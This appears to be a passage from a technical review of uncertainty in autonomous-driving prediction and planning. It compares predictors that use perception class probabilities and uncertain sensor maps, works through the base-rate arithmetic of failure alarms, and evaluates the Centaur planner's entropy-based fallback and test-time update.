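These results make the variance less convincing as an alarm, but they do not weaken the case for cautious planning, because RIP chooses its plan without using the variance and because forecasting other vehicles is a different task from judging the planning vehicle's own plan.

### Uncertain classes from perception

A predictor also needs a measure of how reliable its inputs are. Suppose the perception system gives a person beside a bicycle a 60% chance of being a cyclist and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian. If it passes on only the label "cyclist", the predictor may forecast 15 metres of movement in three seconds and almost rule out a 4-metre walk. Given both probabilities, the predictor can include both possibilities in its forecast.

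Shah and colleagues tested whether this improves driving. They compared Trajectron++ with HAICU, the similar predictor that also receives class probabilities. Both supplied forecasts to a planner that keeps the vehicle outside a region around each predicted position. On PUP, a dataset that includes class probabilities, HAICU had the better likelihood and the smaller errors. The driving test used nuPlan in closed loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions affected what happened next. The results for eight-second forecasts were:

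| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best of five forecasts | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Progress relative to a human driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Neither distance error nor likelihood can replace a driving test. HAICU had the largest distance errors and the best driving score, and Shah and colleagues conclude that for this kind of planner, the quality of the whole distribution matters more than distance error. But the constant-velocity model drove better than Trajectron++ even though its fixed standard deviation of 14 centimetres gave it a very poor likelihood. The CommonRoad comparison provides another counterexample. Trajectron++ had a better likelihood than the four-mode predictor of Shao and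 colleagues, but the planner using it collided in 19.5% of runs, compared with 12.5% for the planner using the four-mode predictor, when both planners used the worst-case mode.

The nuPlan result also provides little evidence about class uncertainty, because nuPlan has no class probabilities. HAICU was trained with them but could not use them in the test.

A second experiment by Shah and colleagues multiplied the predicted covariances by a constant before planning. With HAICU, the driving score was 0.77 for a factor of 1/3, 0.73 for the original covariances and 0.64 for a factor of 5. The fivefold covariances did not make driving safer, as the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.0 seconds, though with large standard errors. Shrinking the covariances allowed more progress but also reduced the time to collision. With Trajectron++, no scaling brought the score above 0.58.

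### Uncertain maps

Many vehicles now build their map from cameras and other sensors while driving. If the mapping system mistakes a straight lane for a sharp turn, a predictor that treats the map as exact will confidently forecast the turn. Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, therefore give each lane line a Gaussian distribution with covariance

Σ = D + κLLᵀ

D holds the independent noise of each coordinate, L describes errors that neighbouring points share, and κ, which increases gradually during training, is the weight of the shared part. Earlier methods treated the points as independent, which makes the predictor overconfident about where the lane runs. For example, if a line has 50 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, its average position is uncertain by only 7 centimetres when the errors are independent, but by the full 0.5 metres when a badly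 calibrated camera has shifted the whole line. Counting one signal several times makes an intention filter overconfident about a lane change in a similar way.

On nuScenes, the predictor HiVT had the following errors with the best of the tested mapping systems:

| Map given to the predictor | Error of the best of six forecasts | Final error above 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor map treated as exact | 0.379 m | 8.5% |
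| Sensor map, independent uncertainty | 0.366 m | 7.6% |
| Sensor map, shared uncertainty | 0.342 m | 5.6% |
| Surveyed map | 0.336 m | 5.4% |

Not all of the improvement comes from knowing the uncertainty. The new training also made the maps more accurate, and the two uncertain versions trained for longer than the exact one. Gogoi and colleagues did not connect the forecasts to a planner. They also measured only distance errors, so their results don't show whether the forecasts widen where the map is doubtful.

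### Alarm thresholds and base rates

Triggering a fallback or a handover requires an alarm, either from an ensemble or from one of the detectors that need less computation. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of bad forecasts and gives a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If 1 forecast in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 forecasts include 100 bad ones, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off for 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. With one forecast per second, a false alarm would occur about every 20 seconds.

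The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be correct. Requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms to 24% if successive forecasts were independent. But successive forecasts share most of their inputs, so a false alarm is likely to persist and the gain would be smaller.

Whether a precision of 1.8% is good enough depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. There are about 55 false alarms for every correct one, so easing off the accelerator is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 55 times as bad as the delay it causes. If each alarm instead requires a person to take over, that person may stop reacting after so many false ones.

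*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tests an alarm for a planner that scores 8,192 possible trajectories for the vehicle. The alarm sorts a sample of these into five directions and goes off when the entropy over the directions is high. It caught 62.8% of failures and was correct in 73.6% of all frames. Only 15.6% of frames were failures, so never raising an alarm would have been correct in 84.4%. These figures imply that the alarm went off in 24% of the frames without failures, and that about a third of its alarms were correct. If only 1 frame in 1,000 were a failure, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make 0.3% of alarms correct.

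When such alarms triggered a fallback to one of 20 safe trajectories, the score for avoiding collisions rose slightly, from 98.4 to at most 99.7, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13. The size of this drop is doubtful, because the failure test implies an alarm rate of only about 30%, and a fallback used that rarely could not reduce average progress that much.

Centaur changes the planner instead of replacing its plan. It computes the change in the network's weights that would lower the entropy, averages it over the last four frames and takes one small step in that direction. The overall score rose from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers, and progress barely fell. Unlike AdaRIP, Centaur needs no demonstrations, so the update contains no new information about which direction is right. On 229 especially difficult frames, the score rose from 56.5 to 74.1,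 but it fell from 71.6 to 59.3 on the 11 that required yielding, for example to pedestrians.
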